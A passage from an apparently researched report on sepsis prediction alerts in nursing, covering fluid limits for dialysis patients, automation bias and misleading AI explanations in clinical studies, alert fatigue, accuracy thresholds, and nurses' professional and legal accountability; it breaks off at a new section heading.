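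The strongest evidence for restraint comes from CLOVERS, a US trial that randomly assigned patients with low blood pressure from sepsis to either a restrictive fluid strategy with earlier use of vasopressors or a liberal fluid strategy. Jorda, Douglas and colleagues (2024) analyzed the 196 participants with advanced kidney disease, 89 of whom were on dialysis, in *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*. By day 90, 21.7% of the restrictive group had died before discharge home, compared with 39.4% of the liberal group. Among the dialysis patients, the figures were 20.5% and 46.7%. Participants without advanced kidney disease did about equally well with either strategy.

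These differences are large, but they come from a small subgroup that the researchers chose after the trial. The liberal group also happened to include more patients with metastatic cancer (15% against 4%). The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this and other factors, but they describe the result as hypothesis-generating and advise against basing treatment decisions on it.

Participants with advanced kidney disease had also received an average of about 1.85 liters of fluid before the trial began, and the trial excluded anyone with signs of fluid overload. Over the next six hours, the typical patient received another 0.4 liters in the restrictive group and 2.3 liters in the liberal group. For a person weighing 80 kilograms, 1.85 liers is about 23 milliliters per kilogram, and the liberal strategy would bring the total to about 52. Prescott and colleagues place most fluid-related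 harm above 50 milliliters per kilogram, so the studies may conflict less than they seem to. A first bolus may be safe for many dialysis patients, but giving much more fluid after it may be dangerous.

None of this supports a rule that dialysis patients with sepsis should get no fluid. Hart had good reason to stop and ask for a physician's decision, but the catheter alone couldn't show how much fluid the woman could tolerate. Yaxley and colleagues found no prospective study designed to answer that question and advise clinicians to decide case by case.

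The nurse can gather much of what the physician needs. The main signs of fluid overload are crackles in the lungs, swollen neck veins and leg swelling. The nurse should also ask when the patient last had dialysis, whether they missed a session and whether they still pass urine. Dialysis patients have a target weight, their weight without excess fluid. A woman who weighs 74 kilograms against a target of 70 may be carrying about four extra liters of fluid. But Yaxley and colleagues warn that this estimate can mislead in critical illness, because fluid may have leaked into the tissues while the blood vessels still have too little.

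If the patient has crackles, needs more oxygen than before or is well above the target weight, the nurse should hold off on the standard bolus and call the prescriber immediately. If the patient has none of these signs but has low blood pressure, the prescriber may still want to give fluid, perhaps in smaller amounts, checking the lungs, oxygen and blood pressure after each. The Society of Critical Care Medicine suggests capillary refill as one guide to whether treatment is restoring circulation. If the patient can't take more fluid, the society's guideline supports starting a vasopressor through a peripheral vein instead of waiting for a central line. It recommends norepinephrine over dopamine, which the physician ordered in one account of Hart's case.

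Low blood pressure still needs urgent treatment. Many dialysis patients usually have high blood pressure, so a modest reading may be a steep fall for them. Prolonged low pressure can also clot a fistula, the surgically joined vessels in the arm that many patients depend on for dialysis. Staff should keep blood pressure cuffs off that arm and normally place intravenous lines elsewhere.

According to the Quality Reporting Center (2024), Medicare's sepsis measure allows a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant to order less than the full 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram if they specify the volume and document a reason, such as kidney failure, heart failure or concern about fluid overload. The measure sets no minimum for the reduced volume. The bedside nurse can't make this exception alone, but can ask the prescriber to write the order and the reason.

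### Alerts that repeat the team's own suspicion

Some models use signs that a clinician was already worried, such as antibiotics in version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model or extra charting in CONCERN. If those signs raised the score, the alert doesn't independently confirm that the team was right to worry.

In Michigan's figures for version 2, a patient with sepsis was about 3.5 times as likely to set off an alert as one without (60% against 17%). Suppose a nurse assesses a patient and thinks the chance of sepsis is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the alert were completely independent of the nurse's reasons, it would raise the odds to 3.5 to 4, or a 47% chance. If it fired only because of the nurse's extra charting, the chance would still be 20%. Most alerts probably fall in between, since the score also uses results that may be new to everyone.

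One nurse's concern can lead to several warnings over a shift. For example, a nurse who is uneasy about a patient at 9 p.m. takes an extra set of vital signs, which helps trigger an alert. A resident on another floor sees the alert and orders antibiotics, and a model that counts antibiotic orders, like version 1, then raises the score again. The nurse who takes over at 11 finds a note expressing concern, an alert, a new antibiotic order and a rising score. All four may stem from the first nurse's unease, even though they look like separate warnings.

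The nurse can check this by comparing the times of the alert, the notes and the orders, or by asking the resident whether they examined the patient or acted on the alert. Suchi Saria, who helped develop TREWS, told Scientific American that tools should identify the signals behind an alert. When a tool lists them, the nurse should look for any the team hadn't noticed. If the list includes a creatinine that has doubled since yesterday, the nurse should tell the physician straight away, because this is new evidence of possible kidney injury. If it contains only the nurse's own observations, the alert adds little to the case for sepsis, but those observations may be enough on their own to justify a call.

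An alert that repeats a nurse's worry can still help if it reaches a physician who hadn't heard about it. But a model that uses charting may miss patients whom nobody has had time to check. On a short-staffed night, it could rate a patient as stable because staff have recorded few observations.

The same circularity can affect published accuracy. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a live alert could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that made it count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch to version 2, but all four health systems had already been using version 1's alerts, so that comparison can't show how many cases alerts in general had added.

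### When a convincing explanation is wrong

A nurse who looks for reasons to doubt an alert will usually find one, because hospital patients are often in pain, frightened or short of sleep. For example, a woman two days after bowel surgery triggers a sepsis alert with a pulse of 122. She rates her pain at seven out of ten and says she feels anxious. Pain and anxiety can both raise the pulse, so a nurse could easily dismiss the alert.

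But if the join in her bowel has started to leak, that could also cause pain, a fast pulse and a feeling that something is badly wrong. Her anxiety may therefore be a symptom of sepsis. Since anxiety fits equally well whether or not she has sepsis, it is poor evidence against the alert.

The nurse can test whether pain explains the fast pulse. If the woman's blood pressure, breathing and alertness are normal for her, and her abdomen is soft, the nurse can give the prescribed pain relief and set a time to check again, perhaps in 30 minutes. If pain was the cause, her pulse should come down as she gets more comfortable. If she is comfortable but her pulse is still 120, something else is causing it, and the nurse should call the surgical team. The nurse should also look for findings that pain can't easily explain, such as a fever, falling blood pressure, new confusion or very little urine, and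 call without waiting for the medicine to work if any are present. Opioids can themselves lower blood pressure and cause drowsiness, so the nurse should record her blood pressure and alertness before giving the dose.

Prescott and colleagues estimate that 10% to 30% of patients initially treated for sepsis have a final diagnosis other than bacterial infection. This range covers only patients whom clinicians had decided to treat. It doesn't apply to everyone with an alert, because false alarms are far more common in that group. Still, it supports checking for other causes while the team prepares to treat.

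The guideline also limits how long that search should take. For a patient with possible sepsis but no shock, it suggests a rapid investigation and, if concern about infection persists, antibiotics within three hours of first suspecting sepsis. If infection seems unlikely, it suggests holding off on antibiotics while watching the patient closely. For possible septic shock, it recommends antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour. If the woman's alert raised a real suspicion of sepsis at 2 p.m., the three hours would end at 5 p.m., even if two nurses had each decided to wait a little longer for the pain relief to work.

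Prescott and colleagues advise against ruling out sepsis based on a single biomarker or diagnostic test. Only about 10% to 20% of patients with sepsis have positive blood cultures. If the woman's lactate is normal but she looks worse than she did an hour ago, she still needs a surgeon to see her.

The wording of the nurse's note affects how the next nurse responds. "False alert, patient anxious" could discourage that nurse from looking again. "Pulse 122, possibly pain, medicine given at 2:10, recheck due at 2:40" records the explanation as a guess and gives a time to test it.

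## Whether nurses can tell good advice from misleading advice

A nurse responding to an alert reads it before seeing the patient, and a high score can make an ordinary pulse look worrying. Telling nurses to use their own judgment doesn't help much if the alert has already changed it. In 2025, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, published an experiment on how strongly an AI prediction affects people's assessment of a patient, and whether they notice when the prediction is wrong.

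### The Ohio State experiment

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses simulated monitoring patients remotely. Each participant reviewed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results in 10 past intensive care cases, then rated their concern from 0 to 10.

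Participants had no AI help for some cases. For others, the display added the predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations highlighting the relevant data, or both. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct. They did 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

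A drop of more than 100% is possible because the measure is how well people separated emergencies from non-emergencies. Suppose that without AI, participants give emergencies an average rating of 7 and stable patients an average of 4, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would close it, so the ratings would no longer distinguish the two groups. A 120% decline would reverse it, and participants would worry slightly more about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

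The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own, so people could in principle have caught its errors. But when participants saw a misleading prediction for one of these cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

Adding annotations made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away." Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect.

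Further analysis suggested that participants couldn't reliably recognize whether a prediction was right. The researchers think this happened because the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, not because they lacked effort or consciously decided to leave the matter to the AI. If so, a conscientious nurse is also at risk, and studying the same screen more carefully may not help.

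Only 12 participants, less than 3%, were licensed nurses, so the results mostly describe students. The analysis took clinical experience into account, and according to the AI Frontiers article, years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI mistake. But 12 nurses are too few to show how someone with 15 years on a ward would have done.

The participants also had no patient in front of them, so the only evidence against a wrong prediction was more data on the same screen. A ward nurse who sees "low risk" beside the name of a man who is gray and sweating has much stronger evidence against the prediction, and can call a colleague to look at him. The experiment more closely matches the work of a virtual nurse, who sits at a distant screen and sends bedside staff to patients.

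Time pressure on a ward could also make nurses rely more on AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with pathology experts, participants relied more on the AI under time pressure. This isn't always harmful, because following good advice can make up for having too little time to think, but a nurse with six patients has less chance to notice bad advice.

The figures of 96% to 120% apply only to the most misleading predictions. They don't show how often a real tool produces such predictions, or whether using the tool would make nurses perform worse on average. An average could also hide a disastrous error on one patient behind small gains on many others.

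### Following wrong advice and trusting silence

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. This bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, like the resident who gave insulin to a patient whose meal hadn't arrived. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning.

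The AI Frontiers article gives an imagined example of an omission. A night nurse in an understaffed surgical wing uses a dashboard to decide which alarms matter. It labels one patient "low risk," so the nurse moves on, and minutes later the patient's oxygen level plunges. The algorithm had missed a slow rise in heart rate over several hours.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that withholds predictions likely to be wrong, and found that this only partly restored clinicians' accuracy. The 259 clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when they worked alone, 50% when they saw inaccurate predictions, and 55% when the software withheld those predictions.

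When the AI gave no prediction, the clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The increase occurred only among clinicians who had never used AI in practice.

On a ward, the absence of an alert may mean only that someone muted the alerts or hasn't charted the latest vital signs. Errors of omission are also harder to learn from. If a nurse gives an unnecessary treatment after an alert, the chart records both, and a colleague may question them, but nothing in the chart prompts anyone to ask about an alert that never fired.

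### Whether explanations protect

Developers often respond to these worries by adding explanations to the software's advice. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how well people cope with plausible but wrong explanations. They randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one while answering 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and drew a false conclusion.

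Solan (2026) reports in *Study*, a news article on the trial, that students got 21% of the questions right without an explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted. That amounts to about 64% of all the group's answers, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations.

Both correct and misleading explanations made students more confident. With correct explanations, they were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but with misleading explanations they were about equally confident either way. A nurse who feels sure after reading a fluent explanation should therefore not treat that feeling as evidence that the advice is correct.

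The students hadn't begun their main clinical training, and a score of 21% is about what guessing would achieve on questions with five options, so they had little knowledge to test an explanation against. Oddly, misleading explanations steered many answers while correct ones hardly helped, so the trial is better evidence that wrong explanations do harm than that correct ones are useless. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that the test was artificial and that nobody supervised the students' use of AI.

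Qualified physicians have trouble with explanations too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 71% of questions correctly unaided and 83% with a language model's help. A supporting citation raised the rate at which they accepted correct advice from 34% to 77%, but lowered the rate at which they resisted incorrect advice from 92% to 35%. The physicians had judged for themselves whether each source supported the answer, so a source that seems to fit can still accompany a wrong answer.

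Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found no consistent benefit from explanations of AI advice. Of the 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that people did worse. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in it.

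Differences in what the explanations contained probably account for some of this disagreement. Two studies in the review found that explanations about the particular patient worked better than general descriptions of the model. A nurse can recount the patient's breaths if the explanation lists a breathing rate of 41, but has nothing to check if it only describes the pattern as "consistent with early sepsis," even though that wording may sound more authoritative.

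The review is a limited guide to ward alerts because only three of the 45 studies recruited nurses and only two took place in real clinical settings. Most of the studies concerned medical images, where the clinician and the AI look at the same picture, but a bedside nurse can obtain evidence that the software doesn't have.

### Whether experience protects

Experience seems to help, but not enough for a senior nurse to feel safe. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

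*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) summarizes a study by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had softened the skin around wounds. Correct AI recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect ones significantly reduced accuracy. Participants with more work experience were less susceptible to incorrect advice.

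Physicians did better in a study of skin diagnosis with nearly 800 participants, published in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that experienced primary care physicians stayed as accurate when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students were more likely to defer to the AI, and laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%. Orson Xu, who led the study, suggests that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while others may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

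In their review, Jackson and colleagues found that experts generally trusted AI less and accepted its advice less often. This makes experts less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to let correct advice change a mistaken first impression. AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six, and experts more in two.

A nurse might also hope to learn whether a particular tool gives good advice by seeing how patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians can do this. In two online experiments, physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 invented patients. An AI had labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the screen showed whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the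 drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The drug's true effectiveness was therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" but 56% of the others. Afterward, they rated its effectiveness at 70 for the first group and 51 for the second.

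In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both.

Acting on the labels probably made them harder to correct. A physician who treats nearly everyone in the "highly sensitive" group sees many recoveries after treatment and has few untreated patients to compare them with. The same could happen with a sepsis alert. If a unit gives antibiotics to every flagged patient and most of them go home, the staff may come to believe the alert was usually right. To check this, they would need to know how many of those patients had an infection.

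These tasks were much simpler than clinical work. The physicians had no history, examination or laboratory results, and nobody told them whether the AI was reliable. They had reason to trust the label at first, but most still hadn't discarded it after seeing 60 outcomes, despite averaging more than 10 years' professional experience. In the first experiment, their general attitude toward AI made no significant difference, so skepticism alone may not be enough to protect a nurse from misleading advice.

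### Alert fatigue

Too many useless alerts can cause the opposite problem, alert fatigue, in which nurses dismiss alerts by reflex instead of looking at the patient and then deciding whether the alert is wrong. A nurse who closes every alert unread will miss the patients whose alerts are correct.

A nurse can have alert fatigue and automation bias at the same time. One who dismisses most sepsis alerts without reading them may still feel reassured when a patient has no alert.

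*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing color-coded deterioration scores, automatic suggestions for documentation and software that reordered nurses' task lists. The researchers classified 26.8% of the nurses as over-trusting, 41.0% as balanced and 32.2% as resistant.

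Alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with an intention to override alerts. On a scale from 8 to 40, the average intention score was 9.4 among nurses with low alert fatigue and 18.9 among those with high alert fatigue. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 24, so even the nurses with high alert fatigue weren't, on average, planning to reject most alerts.

Nurses on night or rotating shifts had override scores about 24% higher than day staff, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for alert fatigue, distress, sleep and similar factors. Moral distress, which Melissa Beebe described after her leukemia patient's blood draw, accounted for about a third of the association between alert fatigue and override intention. That part of the association was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up on their unit. Nurses who can say openly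 that an alert looks wrong may have less reason to dismiss it quietly.

The survey can't fully support the names the researchers gave its three groups of nurses. They formed the groups from nurses' answers about fatigue, distress, workload, sleep, resilience and how safe they felt speaking up, and chose the names after comparing the groups' attitudes to AI. The "over-trusting" nurses had the lightest burdens and the least intention to override AI, but the survey didn't test whether they would follow a wrong alert.

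Clej and colleagues also measured only intentions and had no records of what nurses did when an alert appeared. They asked nurses whether they would dismiss a high risk score for a stable patient. A nurse who says yes may be careless or right, depending on how they know the patient is stable. Only one in five of these nurses had received formal training on any of the tools, so many answers may reflect general opinions about AI. A survey taken at a single time can't show whether alert fatigue causes resistance or whether nurses who distrust the tools find their alerts more tiring.

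### How accurate a tool would need to be

If people can't reliably spot wrong advice, a hospital might instead require the tool to be wrong less often. Tajima built a simulation to estimate how accurate it would have to be. The basic formula is:

error rate = reliance × (1 − A)

Here *A* is the AI's accuracy, from 0 to 1, and reliance is the probability that the nurse follows its advice. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the nurse follows it 88% of the time, the error rate is 0.88 × 0.30, or about 26%.

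Reliance itself depends on the tool, the nurse and the task:

reliance = 0.471 + 0.201*A* − 0.20*E* + 0.20*C* + 0.10*AE* + 0.10*AC*

*E* is the nurse's years of experience divided by 10, and *C* is the complexity of the task, from 0 to 1. For a nurse with no experience on a highly complex task, *E* is 0 and *C* is 1, which gives the 88% above. To keep this nurse's error rate below 10%, the AI would have to be right at least 89% of the time. That minimum falls to 88% for a nurse with 10 years' experience on the same task, and to 81% if that nurse's task is simple.

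Tajima took the first two numbers in the reliance formula from three experiments in which 3,502 laypeople recruited online used an AI to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The other four numbers are Tajima's assumptions, guided by earlier research. The model therefore assumes that experience reduces reliance, so its results can't confirm this. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative, not standards for nursing.

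The basic formula also assumes that a nurse who ignores the AI is always right. Tajima offers a second version that drops this assumption, where *p* is the nurse's accuracy when working alone:

error rate = reliance × (1 − A) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − p)

If the nurse is right 80% of the time alone and again follows a 70% accurate AI in 88% of cases, the error rate is 0.264 + 0.024, or about 29%, compared with 20% without the AI. Both versions assume the nurse is equally likely to follow good and bad advice, which is too pessimistic if nurses catch some of the AI's errors. Tajima also tried a version that allows for this.

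A single accuracy figure is a poor test of a sepsis alert. When Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, 4.1% of the encounters at Michigan involved sepsis. A tool that never fired would have been right for about 96% of those encounters, easily passing the 89% threshold while missing every case. Passing that threshold therefore doesn't prove that a tool is safe for a hospital to rely on.

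In the speed-dating data, people adjusted their reliance on the AI very little in response to its stated accuracy. In one experiment, they agreed with it about 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate, and 82% of the time when told it was 95% accurate. If nurses behave the same way, telling them that a tool is weak won't by itself make them follow it much less often.

### Judging the patient before seeing the advice

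The most promising way for nurses to avoid deferring too much to an AI is to form an opinion before reading its advice. In Xu's study of skin diagnosis, people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Columbia DBMI reports that even physicians did so, particularly when the advice came with an explanation.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment outside health care that supports the same conclusion. The experiment had three groups of 80 trainee teachers. One group judged each classroom scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation, one saw the recommendation first, and one had no AI. Half the recommendations were misleading, and the group that judged first was less susceptible to them. But that group also recorded an answer and went through a neutral review stage, so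 the order may not be the only reason.

Other studies are less encouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial in which some physicians used an AI from the start of a case, while others wrote down their own assessment and then gave it to the AI for a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both approaches improved diagnostic performance compared with conventional resources. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice first.

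These results may conflict less than they seem to. If the advice is nearly always right, people who see it first and follow it will score well. Making a judgment before seeing the advice mainly helps when the advice is wrong. This could be especially useful for sepsis alerts, because most flagged patients don't have sepsis, but none of these trials tested nurses with ward alerts.

Alerts also appear unrequested, so a nurse often can't avoid seeing one before assessing the patient. The nurse can still record a level of concern about each patient at the start of the shift, as nurses did at the Mayo Clinic, so that a later alert can't influence it. When an alert fires, the nurse can examine the patient before opening the explanation or the list of recommended treatments. This needn't delay the response, because the nurse is going to the bedside anyway.

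### Training and displays of uncertainty

General teaching about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect clinicians from misleading advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy program. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave some of them suggestions with deliberate errors. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had taken the program, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. In the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, knowing more about AI either made no difference to performance or was associated with doing worse.

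Asking people to think about how much to trust the AI hasn't clearly helped either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who did this were no more accurate than those who didn't. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and the exercise included no feedback to correct them.

A specific warning may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which 175 university students classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease with an AI's help. Warning them that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it. But these were students looking at colored cells, and nurses could stop reading a warning that appears with every alert.

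*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. This seems sensible because nurses could practice noticing when the advice conflicts with the patient's condition, but the review offers it as a proposal, not a tested method. Telling nurses afterward which of their responses to alerts were right is also plausible, but none of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review had tried it.

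Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested displaying an AI's uncertainty. In one, showing how certain the AI was improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain, perhaps because they stopped checking. Showing certainty could therefore do the most harm when the AI is highly certain but wrong. In the other study, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain but didn't help non-experts.

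The wording of the alert may also matter. One study in the review found that clinicians agreed with AI more often when its output was worded as an instruction than when it gave the same kind of information neutrally. An alert that reads "sepsis risk has risen since noon" leaves the nurse to find out why, a step that is easier to skip when the alert reads "start sepsis fluids." A nurse who sees an instruction like this should ask what information the alert would have given without it.

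## Who answers for the decision

Nursing's professional bodies agree that a nurse who gives fluids in response to an AI alert is accountable for giving them, even if the alert is worded like an order, such as "start sepsis fluids". They offer much less guidance on cases where no nurse could have spotted the tool's error. Critics argue that the nurse is then blamed for other people's choices.

### What professional bodies ask of a nurse

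The American Nurses Association (ANA) describes its Code of Ethics for Nurses, revised in 2025, as a "nonnegotiable moral standard" for every setting (*Preface*). Provision 4, in the passage *Responsibility and Accountability for Nursing Practice*, treats systems that assist in care as adjuncts to a nurse's knowledge and skill, so nurses remain accountable for their practice even when the technology fails. They are accountable for choosing not to act as well as for acting, so the lack of an alert doesn't excuse a nurse who walks past a gray, sweating patient.

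Under the same passage, nurses need factual grounds to accept or reject a role or an assignment, such as their training, their experience and the risk to the patient. The same standard makes sense for refusing a step in a protocol. Adam Hart met it by pointing to a dialysis catheter. Refusing because "that tool is always wrong" wouldn't be enough, even if most of the tool's alerts are false.

The Code says a nurse and an institution may share responsibility in some circumstances, but gives no rule for dividing it. It also says nurses "ought" to raise institutional problems that get in the way of ethical practice. According to the Code's introduction, "ought" implies a moral imperative, while "should" doesn't necessarily. Reporting a protocol that repeatedly calls for large volumes of fluid for dialysis patients is therefore one of a nurse's stronger duties under the Code.

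In *Considerations Related to Ethics, Technology, and Policy*, the association asks nurses to understand how the data they enter affects later decisions and alerts, a duty under Provision 7. For instance, late charting leaves the model working from old data.

The ANA's position statement on AI, *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Stokes, 2022), is older. It quotes the 2015 Code to the same effect and adds that nurses who bring AI into their practice are responsible for ensuring that it is valid and for continuing to evaluate its reliability. No bedside nurse can do this for a model with 66 features. Stokes also accepts that many record systems run on algorithms protected as trade secrets, which makes it unrealistic to expect transparency. The statement calls for regulations that hold developers "morally accountable," which is much weaker than making them pay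 for an injury.

In April 2026, the American Nurses Association (ANA) convened nursing leaders for a Think Tank on AI. The group's findings list unclear accountability and liability among the significant risks (ANA, 2026). *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the group considers opaque "black box" systems incompatible with professional accountability and wants nurses to be the final authority in all care decisions. The group also warns that nurses' licenses may be at risk when a decision influenced by AI turns out badly.

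Both of those principles are hard to apply on a ward. A nurse who took the one about black boxes literally would have to ignore nearly every alert from a learned model, so it makes more sense as buying advice for hospitals. "Final authority" is also misleading if it suggests that a bedside nurse can prescribe dopamine or cancel a physician's order for cultures. Hart could refuse to give the fluids himself, but only a prescriber could change the treatment. The ANA also writes, in *Artificial intelligence is changing nursing*, that nurses must remain "the accountable decision-makers for patient care," which puts them in a poor position when they can't change the decision.

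The American Academy of Nursing, an honorary and policy body, approved its own statement, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, in February 2026. The Academy asks individual nurses mainly to keep learning about AI and to help patients understand it, but directs most of its demands at regulators and health systems. It calls for human oversight in every organization's AI policy, understandable explanations for the output of any tool used in patient care, and clear ways to escalate when a recommendation conflicts with a nurse's judgment.

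The regulator in Alberta, Canada, gives nurses the most detailed instructions. Under *Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 practice advice from the College of Registered Nurses of Alberta, the nurse holds primary responsibility for care decisions and should check AI output against their own assessment, the patient's history and clinical guidelines. A nurse who can't verify the output should ask the employer or the vendor for assurance that it is reliable. Nurses also have to keep up basic skills, such as calculating doses, so they can tell when a tool has made a mistake.

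Some of the Alberta college's advice seems to have been written for tools that a nurse chooses to open. The college says nurses should use only AI with built-in explanations and should get the patient's informed consent before each use. A nurse has no chance to do either when a sepsis model rescores every patient every 15 minutes. The college acknowledges that some digital tools run without the user's awareness, but it doesn't explain how a nurse could get consent for them.

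Outside North America, the International Council of Nurses, a federation of national nursing associations, takes much the same position as the ANA. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) write that the Council's code makes nurses personally responsible and accountable for ethical practice, including for their judgment when they accept or delegate a task. They add that such documents are professional guidance and don't determine who is legally liable.

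### The licensing board, the employer and the court

A nurse may have to answer to three bodies for the same decision, and each can reach its own conclusion. The details vary by state and country, but this section describes the general pattern in the United States.

| | Who decides | What they ask | What the nurse can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional accountability | The state board of nursing | Did the nurse practice safely and within scope? | The license, or the freedom to practice without conditions |
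| Employment discipline | The hospital | Did the nurse follow policy? | The job, pay or a clean record |
| Legal liability | A court, or the parties in a settlement | Did care below a reasonable nurse's standard injure the patient? | Money, though the employer or an insurer often pays |

A board can discipline a nurse even if the patient comes to no harm, whereas a malpractice claim generally requires an injury. An employer can discipline a nurse whom neither a board nor a court would fault. A board or an expert witness may use the ANA's Code to show what the profession expects, although the Code isn't a law. South Carolina's nurse-licensing site carries the ANA's AI statement, *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, so nurses there should at least know its guidance.

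Suppose a nurse follows a sepsis protocol and gives 2.1 liters of fluid to a woman with a dialysis catheter, without examining her or calling anyone. Her lungs fill with fluid and she needs a ventilator. A board would probably ask why the nurse didn't notice the catheter, or noticed it and said nothing. Under the Code, the computer's alert is not a defense. The hospital is less likely to discipline the nurse, because the nurse did what its policy required.

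The nurse's lawyer could use the protocol as evidence that the care was reasonable, but a protocol usually doesn't excuse a nurse who ignored an obvious danger. The woman would also have to show that the fluid caused the injury, which could be difficult because most studies of patients with kidney disease haven't found that the standard first volume does harm. Her lawyers would probably sue the hospital too, since it wrote the protocol and employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work.

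The developer may have the best defense here. If the woman did have sepsis, the model's estimate was right, and the mistake was in the treatment the hospital attached to it. The developer would have more to answer for if a software fault had made the estimate wrong, or if the company had exaggerated the tool's accuracy.

Suppose a nurse overrides a correct alert, deciding that a woman with a fast pulse after bowel surgery is only anxious, and by morning the woman is in septic shock from a leak. A board should ask what the nurse knew at the time. If the nurse examined the woman, treated her pain and called the surgeon when her pulse stayed high, the nurse acted reasonably even if the diagnosis came late. Closing the alert from the desk without examining her would be much harder to defend.

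The nurse is at greater risk of discipline by the employer here than in the dialysis case, because the nurse departed from the protocol. The record also shows exactly when the alert appeared and when the nurse made the decision, and a jury that already knows the outcome may think the warning was more obvious than it was. The woman's lawyers would still have to show that earlier treatment would have helped her.

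Nurses have an incentive to comply with alerts, because a nurse who follows a bad alert can partly blame the protocol, while one who overrides a good alert may have to defend the decision alone. Melissa Beebe, who said she needed a physician's approval to override, described the same pressure. UC Davis disputes her account of its rules, but a nurse who believes she needs approval will act on that belief.

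Hospitals may also judge overrides on an unfair sample. Among 1,000 encounters at Michigan, the Epic model would flag 188 patients, and 163 of them wouldn't have sepsis. If nurses examine all 163 and correctly hold off on sepsis treatment, probably nobody will review those decisions. If they wrongly hold off for one of the other 25, the hospital may investigate. A manager who sees only that case could conclude that nurses override alerts carelessly, even though they were right in 163 of 164 overrides.

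### The argument that the blame falls on the wrong person

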